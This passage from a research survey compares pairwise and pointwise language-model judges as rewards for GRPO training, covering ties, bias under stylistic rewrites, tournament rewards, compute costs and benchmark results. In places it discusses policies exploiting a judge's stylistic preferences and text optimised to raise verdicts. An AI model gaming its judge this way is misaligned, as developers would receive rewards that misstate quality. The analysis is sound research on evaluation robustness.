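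If the MT-Bench scores were also whole numbers, ties would have kept the pointwise flip rate down. A response that is one point behind has to gain two points to overtake the other, because gaining one only produces a tie. A pair that starts out tied can't flip, because it has no less-preferred response to rewrite. Suppose that 60% of the pairs were tied, as when GPT-5 scored Landesberg's pairs, and that the tied pairs still counted in the total. A flip rate of 9% would then mean that about 22% of the pairs that could flip did so, which would halve the gap between the formats.

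Ties on a short scale can hide large differences in quality. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 score 16 responses to the same prompt, some right and some wrong. On a scale from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the responses tied for the top score on average, even when the judge reasoned first. On a scale from 1 to 100, with an instruction to use the whole range, only 2 to 4 did. Opus's top choice was correct 67% of the time on the short scale and 91% on the long one. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 directly compared pairs it had scored equally, and it was right 66% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94% when they differed widely.

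Pairwise judges have the opposite problem of picking a winner even when two answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models evaluate 29 pairs of strong answers, comparing each pair 50 times and scoring each answer 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, and an average of 13.6% of their verdicts went against their own majority verdict for the pair. A small change in wording may be enough to reverse such a weak preference.

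### When one response is worse

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether the pointwise judges could detect differences that mattered. GPT-4 wrote responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, and the two larger judges compared each with a response that followed them all. The judges identified the better response in both formats, especially when the other broke several instructions.

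When the faulty responses broke one or two instructions, making them more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy but hardly changed pointwise accuracy. A judge that gave everything the same score would have failed this test, so the pointwise advantage is at least partly real. The pointwise judges noticed a single broken instruction, and a confident tone did not make up for it.

However, breaking one instruction out of three is a serious fault on a seven-point scale. The experiment does not show whether a pointwise judge would be as hard to distract when two responses differ only slightly, as rollouts from one policy often do.

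The flip rates on MT-Bench are harder to interpret, because the study had no neutral rewrite for comparison. When the newer o3-mini rewrote the older models' responses to be more assertive, it may also have made them clearer, and any rewording might have flipped some close verdicts. Tone can also be part of a good answer to an open-ended prompt. Tripathi and colleagues measured changes in preference, not accuracy, so some flips may have corrected mistakes.

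Restyling may also have affected how well a response seemed to follow the formatting instructions. For example, one prompt asks for more than five capitalised words. Both versions comply, but the assertive one has more than twice as many capitalised words as the original. A judge asked which response follows the instructions better could prefer the assertive version because of the extra capitals.

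Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, show why a neutral control matters. They tested decision models, which are mostly language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. A note about the identity of the assistant that wrote a response changed about 3% of verdicts beyond chance, and a neutral note saying the assistant was a software engineer changed about 4%. The effect therefore came from adding any note at all, but without the control it would have looked like prejudice.

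### Hidden preferences can still affect training

A low flip rate on whole-number scores is weak evidence that a judge will resist distraction in a training run that uses expected scores, as Liu and colleagues' did. Suppose a group has eight equally good rollouts, four of them assertive, and a judge gives the assertive ones 6.95 and the others 6.90. Rounded to whole numbers, all eight score 7, and a test would record only ties. But with the expected scores, the assertive rollouts would get an advantage of 1 and the others −1, the same as with scores of 7 and 1, because GRPO enlarges tiny gaps.

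In a real group, the rollouts would also differ in quality, which would dilute the effect, but nothing in the algorithm would remove it. Lukassen and colleagues likewise point out that when probabilities are used as rewards, a feature can change the score without ever changing the verdict. Using whole-number scores as rewards would hide small preferences for style, but also many real differences in quality.

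### What distracts newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues also compared two language-model judges from 2024 with five from 2026, all in the pairwise format. They used CALM, a benchmark that adds irrelevant features to prompts and responses, and corrected for how often verdicts change when the same prompt is sent twice. After this correction, swapping the order of the responses changed 37% and 21% of the two older judges' verdicts, but at most 6% of any newer judge's. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded responses, whereas the 2026 judges marked them down. Emotional tone and invented citations swayed the newer judges about as much as the older ones.

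Other work from 2026 also finds that length alone matters less than it used to. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a very small preference for longer responses in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench. This result may not apply to Tripathi and colleagues' prolix responses, which also had elaborate vocabulary. Formatting remains a strong distraction. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose the formatted version of identical content 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

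Subramanian ran one small judge, the decision model Kev-4B, in both pairwise and pointwise formats on CALM. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each change. Ties can't explain the differences in the table, because Kev-4B's scores are fine-grained enough that they almost never tie.

| Change | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer rewritten in an angry tone | 40% | 70% |
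| Better answer rewritten in a fearful tone | 14% | 51% |
| Better answer rewritten in a sad tone | 7% | 44% |
| Worse answer rewritten in a cheerful tone | 99% | 86% |
| Worse answer made longer | 99% | 89% |
| Worse answer given a fake book citation | 76% | 74% |

Negative emotion in the better answer affected pairwise verdicts much more than pointwise ones. Pointwise verdicts were slightly more sensitive to cheerfulness and length in the worse answer, and citations affected both formats about equally. Pairwise judging also responded more to faulty reasoning, which should affect the verdict, turning against the better answer 97% of the time when it contained such reasoning, compared with 74% for pointwise judging. Direct comparison seems to make both relevant and irrelevant differences more noticeable.

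Pointwise judging may seem more robust to tone partly because it makes more mistakes. Kev-4B favoured the wrong answer on about a quarter of the unaltered pairs when it scored answers separately, compared with a tenth when it compared them directly. If a judge already prefers the worse answer, making the better one sadder won't change its verdict, and the test counts this as robustness.

The same problem affects Subramanian's results on RM-Bench, which varies how elaborately each answer is written.

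| Kev-4B | Better answer more elaborate | Same style | Worse answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 87.6% | 80.9% | 61.6% |
| Pointwise accuracy | 74.9% | 70.4% | 62.7% |

From the first column to the last, accuracy drops by 26 points in the pairwise format and 12 in the pointwise one. The pointwise judge loses less mainly because it starts out less accurate. The two formats are about equally accurate when style is misleading, and the pairwise judge is clearly better otherwise, so the smaller drop does not by itself show that the pointwise judge is more robust.

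Stronger judges may not need separate scoring to resist misleading responses. Subramanian had 14 decision models answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response separately. On the misleading pairs in LLMBar, this raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points over direct comparison for four of the weaker models but made no significant difference for the five strongest. Jeong and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models.

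### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning made judges harder to distract in several tests. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that irrelevant features swayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini less than judges that did not reason. It also found that an accurate judge could still be easy to sway. Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning judges stayed more consistent under several kinds of bias.

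Reasoning helped much less with emotional tone in Subramanian's tests, where the judges that reasoned compared responses directly. After the better answer was rewritten in an angry tone, GPT-5.6 kept 9% of its verdicts without reasoning and 14% with it. After a sad rewrite, it kept 21% without reasoning and 31% with it. Two strong models had checked that the rewrites preserved the content. But both original answers reached the right result and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, so a rewrite that made the better answer harder to follow could have made it the worse one.

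No one seems to have published a repeat of Tripathi and colleagues' experiment with text judges that reason in both formats. The closest evidence comes from recorded speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six judges of speech quality, four of which could write explanations in both formats. In one experiment, the researchers made a clip six decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare clips favoured the louder one, with an average preference of 58%. When the judges scored clips separately, only one of the four gave the louder version a significantly higher score. Another gave both versions identical scores, although it preferred the louder one in direct comparison.

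Wordier sentences with the same meaning had a similar effect. The judges preferred them 71% of the time in direct comparisons, compared with 55% for human listeners, but did not consistently give them higher scores when scoring responses one at a time. Emotional delivery, however, significantly affected the scores of four of the five pointwise judges. The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict.

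Huo and colleagues found much the same pattern as Tripathi and colleagues but interpret it differently. Tripathi and colleagues treat stable scores as evidence of robustness, while Huo and colleagues argue that scores often hide a preference that comparison reveals. The judge with identical scores fits Huo and colleagues' interpretation, and the experiment with broken instructions supports Tripathi and colleagues'. Both effects are probably present, in proportions that depend on the judge and the scale.

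### Text optimised to raise the verdict

By contrast, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that absolute scoring was much more susceptible than comparative assessment to text optimised to get a more favourable verdict.

The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of change. When a judge compares two nearly equal responses, a difference in style stands out, and the judge has little else to base its choice on. A judge that sees only one response has nothing to compare it with, so a slightly more confident tone may not affect its score much.

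A pointwise score, however, has a fixed maximum, and text that pushes a response to that maximum succeeds regardless of how good the other responses are. In a pairwise comparison, no score guarantees a win because the response still has to beat the one beside it.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Raina and colleagues did, adds some protection. If a judge chooses the first response with a probability of 0.9, each response wins with a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so the preference for position cancels out to an average of 0.5. A preference for a style does not cancel out, because the response has the same style in either order. Tripathi and colleagues also combined both orders, and their pairwise judges still flipped on about a third of the pairs.

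## How are pairwise verdicts turned into rewards, and at what cost?

A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, but GRPO needs a numerical reward for each rollout. The most direct method is to compare every rollout with all the others in its group and use the share of comparisons it wins as its reward. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size, so many developers instead compare each rollout with one fixed response or hold a tournament.

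### The win-rate reward

Liu and colleagues used the direct conversion. For a rollout in a group of G:

reward = comparisons won / (G − 1)

Suppose the policy writes four rollouts, A to D, and the judge compares each of the six pairs once. If the verdicts rank them in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. If only the verdict between A and C is reversed, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so these three form a cycle, while D still loses to all of them.

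| Rollout | Clean order: wins | Reward | Advantage | With a circle: wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.73 |

The circle becomes a three-way tie, and GRPO reinforces A, B and C equally. One verdict turned C's advantage from negative to positive. D's advantage fell, although D's own results did not change, because GRPO divides by a smaller standard deviation in the second case (0.29 instead of 0.37).

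The mean reward is 0.5 in both cases. Each pair produces exactly one win, so the average rollout wins half of its comparisons for any group size. Liu and colleagues write that the average is "constantly zero", which is true only after GRPO has subtracted the mean. This error does not affect training, since GRPO always subtracts the mean.

A constant mean reward makes training progress harder to monitor, because a group of excellent responses has the same average as a group of terrible ones. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem with its tournament reward and used a separate benchmark to measure progress.

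Win rates also ignore how large the differences in quality are. In the first section, four rollouts with unevenly spaced pointwise rewards had advantages of 1.15, 0.73, −0.52 and −1.36. A pairwise judge that ranked them in the same order would give them the advantages in the clean-order column above. It would give the same advantages to four almost identical rollouts, provided its verdicts formed a clean order. Switching to comparisons therefore doesn't stop GRPO from amplifying tiny differences.

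*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) treats this insensitivity to size as a strength. An absolute score gives the policy a fixed target, and the policy can raise its score without improving its responses, whereas a win rate depends only on how the judge orders the rollouts. A policy can still win by exploiting the judge's preferences, since a rollout with the favoured trait beats one without it.

A verdict also gives little information about why a response won. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a judge's marks on each rubric item determine which response wins, but the winner alone does not reveal which items either response satisfied. *Rubric Curriculum RL* therefore compares rollouts on one criterion at a time. Its informal analysis finds that, in a close comparison on a rubric with K equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict carries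 about 1/K² as much information about one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. With five criteria, that fraction is 1/25, but comparing every pair on each criterion separately would take five times as many verdicts.

### The price of comparing every pair

A group of N rollouts forms N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A pointwise judge needs 8 calls to score 8 rollouts. A pairwise judge needs 28 to compare every pair once, or 56 to compare each pair in both orders, which guards against position bias. With 16 rollouts, the pointwise judge needs 16 calls and the pairwise judge needs 120 or 240.

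Pairwise training took Liu and colleagues roughly six times as long as pointwise training with the same computing resources. Pairwise judging takes 3.5 times as many calls as pointwise judging if each pair is judged in one order, or 7 times as many if it is judged in both, and each call has an extra response to read. A pointwise run of 1,200 steps took them about five days, so a pairwise run of that length would take about a month. They gave the longer training time as their reason for not running larger experiments, and Llama 3.1 8B was the only policy they trained with pairwise judges.

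Two other groups published training times for both formats. Yang and colleagues trained a policy to write research reports using web search. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, trained one to plan trips using maps, timetables and search.

| Study | Rollouts per prompt | Pointwise time | All-pairs time | Increase in calls | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | – | – | 3.5 or 7 times | About 6 times |
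| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 11.5 hours | 88.6 hours | 3.5 times | 7.7 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, *ArenaFlow* | 16 | 57 minutes | 2 hours 2 minutes | 7.5 times | 2.1 times |

The trip-planning study has the largest increase in calls and the smallest increase in time. Its rollouts involve many steps and tool calls, which probably take up much of the training time whichever judge is used. Token use for judging still rose from 0.29 million to 3.87 million.

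In the report-writing study, the number of calls can't explain most of the slowdown. Yang and colleagues also tested a tournament that used 7 calls per prompt and took 59.7 hours, while pointwise scoring used 8 calls and took 11.5 hours. Repeating the tournament four times, for 28 calls, added only 13 hours. Each comparison includes two long reports, which slows the judge, and the policies trained by comparison may also have learned to search or write more.

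Song and colleagues cited the computation needed to compare all pairs as a reason for building a pointwise judge instead.

### Comparing with a fixed response

If the developer prepares one reference response for each prompt, the judge can compare every rollout with it. Eight rollouts then need eight comparisons, the same number of calls a pointwise judge would need.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes this method for open-ended prompts. A rollout earns 1 if it is better than the reference, 0 if it is similar and −1 if it is worse. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a simpler version used to train Shopee's model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, in which a response earns 1 if it is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse.

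With only two possible rewards, two rollouts that both beat the reference get the same reward, even if one is better. The size of the advantage also depends on how many rollouts beat the reference. If one rollout in eight wins, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If four win, the winners get 1 and the losers −1. If all eight win or all eight lose, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

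The reference therefore has to be about as good as the policy. If each rollout independently has an even chance of beating it, all eight rollouts in a group will win or all eight will lose in fewer than 1% of groups. If the chance is only 5%, about 66% of groups will contain no winner. A reference that is well matched at the start can also become too easy to beat as the policy improves.

A judge's confidence can provide a finer reward than a simple win or loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a reasoning judge that compares each response with a fixed reference and reports its confidence that the response is better. The training program converts this confidence into a win probability using the Bradley–Terry formula. A response that narrowly loses can then receive a higher reward than one that loses badly, so a group in which every response loses still provides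 some information for training.

### Why scores bunch, and how comparison can fail too

Developers often use pairwise comparison because pointwise scores stop separating the policy's responses. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this discriminative collapse. As the policy improves, its responses become more alike, and the judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

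A single example illustrates the problem. A judge scored the same group of rollouts several times, and a rollout's score varied between runs about as much as scores varied between rollouts. The differences between rollouts in any one run include this random variation, so they may have contained very little information about quality. GRPO would still scale them up to the usual size.

Yang and colleagues add that a policy may quickly learn to satisfy the easy or stylistic items in a rubric. Every rollout then gets full marks on those items, and the total is a poor measure of performance on harder ones, such as the use of evidence. They also object that the same score can mean different things on different prompts, though this matters little under GRPO.

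Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) had trouble with both formats in *QUEST*, where they trained agents to search the web and write long reports with citations. Their first judge scored each report alone, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion in a rubric. About half of the overall scores were close to 1, which made it very hard to tell good reports from poor ones. Xie and colleagues suspected the judge scored generously because it had nothing to compare each report with.

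A stronger teacher model then wrote a report for every prompt. The judge compared the agent's report with the teacher's and returned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training, the agent's reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so the rewards bunched again, this time with nearly all of them at 0.

The final design keeps the stronger opponent but measures how far behind the agent is. The judge reads both reports together and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted average turns these marks into an overall score between 0 and 1 for each report, and the agent's share of the total is:

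share = agent's score / (agent's score + reference score)

If the agent's report scores 0.70 and the reference scores 0.80, the share is 0.47. Xie and colleagues convert shares into five reward levels. The middle column below gives the equivalent ratio of the two scores.

| Agent's share | Agent's score as a percentage of the reference score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100% or more | 1 |
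| 0.475 to 0.5 | 90% to 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 82% to 90% | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 74% to 82% | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 74% | 0 |

The report that scored 0.70 gets a reward of 0.5, whereas the win-or-lose rule would have given it nothing. Xie and colleagues use levels instead of the share itself so that small fluctuations in the judge's scores matter less. The levels also spread out the rewards, since most of the useful differences in share lie in a narrow band just below 0.5.

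Citations then affect the final reward. A separate model checks whether the cited pages support the agent's claims, and the training program computes:

final reward = level × (0.75 + 0.25 × share of citations supported)

A report at level 0.5 with 80% of its citations supported earns 0.475. Because the two parts are multiplied, a report that earns 0 for its content gets no reward, however good its citations are. Citations can still separate two reports at the same level. This will matter more if the agent improves, because once all its reports match the reference, they all reach level 1.

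In these preliminary experiments, Xie and colleagues both added a second report and replaced a three-point scale with a range from 0 to 10, so either change could have helped correct the generous scoring. In Subramanian's tests, a longer scale alone removed most of the ties. The second failure is easier to interpret, since any judge that reports only wins and losses will give useless rewards when one side always wins.

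### ArenaRL's five tournaments

Comparing rollouts with one another avoids the problem of finding a suitable opponent. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write, compared each response with a random reference. *ArenaRL* (Zhang et al.) objects that this gives only a positive or negative signal, and seeks a full ranking of each group without the computation needed to compare every pair.

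In ArenaRL, each match between two rollouts takes two judge calls, one for each order. The judge scores both rollouts in each call, and the rollout with the higher total wins. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of choosing the matches, described here for a group of eight rollouts.

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of rollouts, which takes 28 comparisons for eight rollouts. Each rollout's win rate determines its rank. Zhang and colleagues treat this ranking as the standard that methods with fewer comparisons should approach.

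Anchor-based ranking takes seven comparisons for a group of eight responses. The policy generates one response, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable token, and the judge compares it with each of the other seven. The scores from these comparisons determine the ranking, with the anchor placed according to its average score. Two responses that both beat the anchor are never compared directly, so their order relative to each other is less reliable.

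A Swiss-system tournament has three rounds of four matches. After the first round, each match pairs rollouts with the same record of wins and losses. Total wins determine the ranking, and ties go to the rollout whose opponents won more matches.

In double elimination, a rollout leaves after its second defeat. This takes about 14 matches, and the initial draw is random.

Seeded single elimination also takes 14 matches. Seven matches against the anchor give a provisional ranking, which sets the seeds for a seven-match knockout. In the first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. A rollout's final rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores separate rollouts eliminated in the same round.

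The provisional ranking matters because a randomly drawn knockout can rank good rollouts too low. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of eight rollouts has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best in the first round and a 3 in 7 chance of meeting it before the final. If it loses in the first round, it ranks fifth at best. Seeding keeps the two apart until the final if the anchor matches identified them correctly.

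The training program then converts ranks into rewards. With eight rollouts, the best gets 1, the next 0.86, and the rest fall in equal steps to 0. Every prompt therefore produces the same set of advantages, from 1.53 for the best rollout to −1.53 for the worst. If three rollouts beat each other in a circle, as in the example with A, B and C, a win-rate reward would give them the same number, but a tournament has to put them in some order. In a knockout, the match that completes the circle may never take place.

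Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each form, using eight rollouts per prompt, and compared each policy's travel plans with those of a stronger model.

| Tournament | Matches per group | Trained policy's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
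| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The paper concludes that seeded single elimination estimates advantages almost as accurately as a full round robin. The evidence is indirect, because the table measures the trained policies and not how closely each tournament reproduced the round-robin ranking. With 250 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly five or six points, so the differences among the five tournament formats could be due to chance. The results show that a policy can learn from half as many matches, but they don't establish which of the shorter tournaments ranks rollouts best.

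Seeded single elimination saves more matches over a round robin as the group grows. With sixteen rollouts, it takes 30 matches instead of 120. In *ArenaFlow*'s comparison, it took 1 hour 16 minutes, only a third longer than pointwise scoring, and used 1.52 million judge tokens, against 3.87 million for the round robin. But it used more tokens per match than the round robin because the judge read the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

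### Repeating a small tournament

Yang and colleagues hold the tournament several times to reduce the effect of random pairings on the scores. In the simplest version of Tournament-GRPO, the training program randomly sorts eight rollouts into four pairs, and the judge picks a winner from each pair using a rubric written for the prompt. Each win earns a point, and the winners advance to two semi-finals and then a final. The champion finishes with 3 points, the other finalist with 2, the losing semi-finalists with 1 each and the remaining four with none.

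One tournament takes only seven calls, but half the group scores zero, so a rollout that lost narrowly to the eventual champion can get the same score as a hopeless one. The program therefore reshuffles all eight rollouts, repeats the tournament and adds up the points. Three tournaments take 21 calls, and a good rollout that met the champion early in one has two more chances to earn points.

The totals are then rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest:

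reward = (points − lowest points) / (highest points − lowest points)

This step gives the tournament reward a fixed range, so that its weight relative to the format reward, a separate reward of 1 that the program adds for following the required output format, does not depend on the number of repeats. Without the format reward, the step would have almost no effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards anyway.

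In another version, the judge sees four rollouts at a time and picks the best two. Eight rollouts need three calls, two in the first round and one in the second. This is no longer strictly pairwise, and each call is longer and harder for the judge. Yang and colleagues suggest that small matches are more useful early in training, when some rollouts are clearly bad, and larger ones later, when differences are subtle. But they trained each setting only once, and the best number of repeats changed between checkpoints with no clear pattern.

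NVIDIA also reduced the number of comparisons for the language model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Each prompt had sixteen responses, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one with the next, which took 16. Each response is shown first in one comparison and second in another, so position bias should largely cancel out without extra calls.

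If wins were the only reward, a response's result would depend heavily on its two neighbours. The NVIDIA judge avoids much of this problem by giving both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, along with a ranking from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's reward is its average score from the two comparisons, so a good response between two excellent ones can still do well. The ranking matters only when the two scores are equal:

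adjustment to the first response = 3.5 − ranking

The second response gets the opposite adjustment. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first gets 5.5 and the second gets 2.5. This puts the tied responses three points apart, while two responses that scored 4 and 3 would be only one point apart. The method combines the two formats, since the judge compares a pair but the reward comes mainly from absolute scores.

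### What laboratories report using

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 commonly describe using pairwise comparison for tasks without a checkable answer. Laboratories differ mainly in how they choose which responses to compare. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models, describes a full round robin among the policy's own responses. Its stated reason is that absolute scores for subjective tasks vary too much. NVIDIA also compared all pairs of responses for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), to get high-quality training signals, although *Nemotron 3 Nano* had described this approach as requiring far too much computation for large groups of responses.

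ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a pairwise judge for tasks such as creative writing and summarisation. The judge answers whether one response is better than another, and the probability it gives to "YES" or "NO" becomes the reward. The paper reports that this made training more stable, especially when the same run included tasks with checkable answers. It suggests that a conventional reward model sometimes gives extreme scores, which combine poorly with the rewards from the checkers.

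The ByteDance researchers also say that comparing responses directly keeps the judge from focusing too much on irrelevant details. Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite for stylistic details such as a confident tone. Both could be right about their own judges, because the ByteDance judge was trained on human preferences and Tripathi and colleagues used general models. However, more stable training is not evidence that a judge ignores style.

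Laboratories that use pairwise comparison still score single responses for some tasks. MiniMax used a five-grade scale to check responses against a known answer when the wording varied too much for a simple program to check. StepFun judged research reports against a rubric, marking each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. This is close to the method that Xie and colleagues found produced inflated scores. NVIDIA used a language model to check whether Nemotron 3 Nano had followed complex instructions in a conversation.

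Some developers also adjust the reward for length. While training Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA found that the model's responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the answer, and the judge did not receive that reasoning. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses shorter than others in the group, and a further bonus for the shortest one if its quality score was in roughly the top fifth. It reports that this reduced verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

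*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which covers tasks such as role-playing, gives the largest reward to the shortest winning response. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the training program leaves tied responses out of the update instead of giving them a reward of zero. When the responses in a group are nearly equal in quality, this keeps undecided verdicts from moving the policy in either direction, but the compute used to generate and compare the tied responses contributes nothing to training.

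## Do pairwise rewards produce better models?

In the controlled comparisons of 2026, policies trained with pairwise rewards usually scored higher than those trained with pointwise rewards. The gains were largest on tests where a judge compares two responses, and mostly small on tests that score each response alone or check it with a program. In three of the main studies, the judge that supplied the reward also graded some or all of the results, so part of the gain may come from the policy learning that judge's preferences.

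A more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise judge on the same preference data. The pairwise judge was much better at ranking responses, but the policies trained with it were only marginally better. The reward in that experiment was the probability that a rollout beats the policy's most likely response. Rewarding each rollout for the number of other rollouts in its group that it beat worked better, and raised the policy's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%. Both rewards rely on comparisons, so the result shows that how verdicts are converted into rewards matters, but not whether pairwise or pointwise judging is better.

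### One policy, one judge, many rewards

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats directly in *MatrixReward*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt, and changed the reward between runs. Another model wrote three to five weighted criteria for each prompt, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged responses against them in both formats. The table shows results on four benchmarks of open-ended chat and writing, each scored out of 100.

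| Reward | Judge sees | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | One response | 63.9 | 33.1 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| One overall score, DAPO | One response | 68.2 | 33.5 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| MatrixReward built from scores | One response | 72.3 | 36.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 57.9 |
| Order of win rates | Two responses | 83.1 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 61.5 |
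| Win rate | Two responses | 83.6 | 40.0 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 61.8 |
| MatrixReward | Two responses | 85.4 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |

DAPO has the highest average of the pointwise baselines, but it also changes the optimisation algorithm, so comparing two versions of GRPO is a cleaner test of the reward. Replacing GRPO's single overall score per rollout with win rates raises the average by 7 points.

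MatrixReward has the judge compare every pair of rollouts on one criterion at a time. With eight rollouts and four criteria, this produces a table of 32 win rates. The training program gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ widely and less to criteria that largely repeat one another. It combines these weights with the importance that each criterion had from the start. It then finds the best and worst values that any rollout reached on each criterion, and measures each rollout's distance from both sets of values:

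reward = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from best)

In one example, the policy wrote eight poems about a girl who doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings will stay. The strongest poem was a distance of 0.232 from the worst values and 0.013 from the best, which gave it a reward of 0.95. The weakest poem got 0.07.

Shen and colleagues also filled the same table with separate scores instead of comparisons, leaving the later steps unchanged. The average fell by five points, to 57.9. This is still higher than any ordinary pointwise baseline, so some of MatrixReward's benefit comes from how it combines the criteria.

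The pairwise gain probably comes from the judge seeing two responses together, not from discarding the size of the differences between scores. *GOPO* (2026) proposes scoring responses as usual and then keeping only their order within the group. It reports higher rewards than GRPO throughout training, but in Shen and colleagues' test the method averaged 53.5, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

The benefit of judging one criterion at a time is less certain. MatrixReward beat the plain win-rate reward by only 1.2 points, and with four criteria it needs 112 judge calls per group instead of 28. When Shen and colleagues replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the same win rates, the score fell to 59.8, two points below the plain win-rate reward. They report no repeated training runs, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

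### Does the gain depend on how the test is marked?

Almost all of the pairwise gain comes from two of the four benchmarks. Compared with DAPO, ranking by win rate gains 15 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard v2, but loses 0.7 on WildBench and stays level on WritingBench. A cleaner comparison is between GRPO with win rates and GRPO with scores, where win rates gain 19.8, 6.9, 0.4 and 1.0 points on the same benchmarks, in the same order. A second policy, Qwen2.5-7B, shows the same pattern, with gains of 31.3, 4.7, 0.8 and 2.3.

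AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 normally measure how often a judge prefers a model's response over a fixed baseline model's, while WritingBench normally scores each response alone. WildBench exists in both forms, and Shen and colleagues do not specify which they used. If they used the single-response form, the large gains appear only on the comparative tests. Otherwise, WildBench is a counterexample, because it is a comparative test without a large gain.

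One explanation is that the policy learned what wins comparisons with this particular judge, which had nearly the same task in training and testing, choosing the better of two responses. Judges often respond more strongly to tone when they compare responses than when they score them (see the earlier section on distraction), so a policy trained on comparisons could learn a style that wins them without making its responses more useful. Shen and colleagues do not report response lengths, which would have shown whether the policies had simply learned to write more.

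However, a comparison can also make a small real improvement look large. Suppose that training raises the quality of every response by 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Scores on a test that grades each response on its own would rise by only 2 points out of 100. But if the quality gaps between the old responses and the baseline's were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4, the win rate would rise from 50% to 69%. This could explain why the win-rate reward gained 1 extra point on WritingBench and 20 on AlpacaEval 2. It explains the ranking reward's results less well, because the policy trained with that reward did no better than DAPO on WritingBench.

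Judging the same responses both in pairs and individually would help separate the two explanations. Without that test, the best evidence comes from other studies that scored responses individually.

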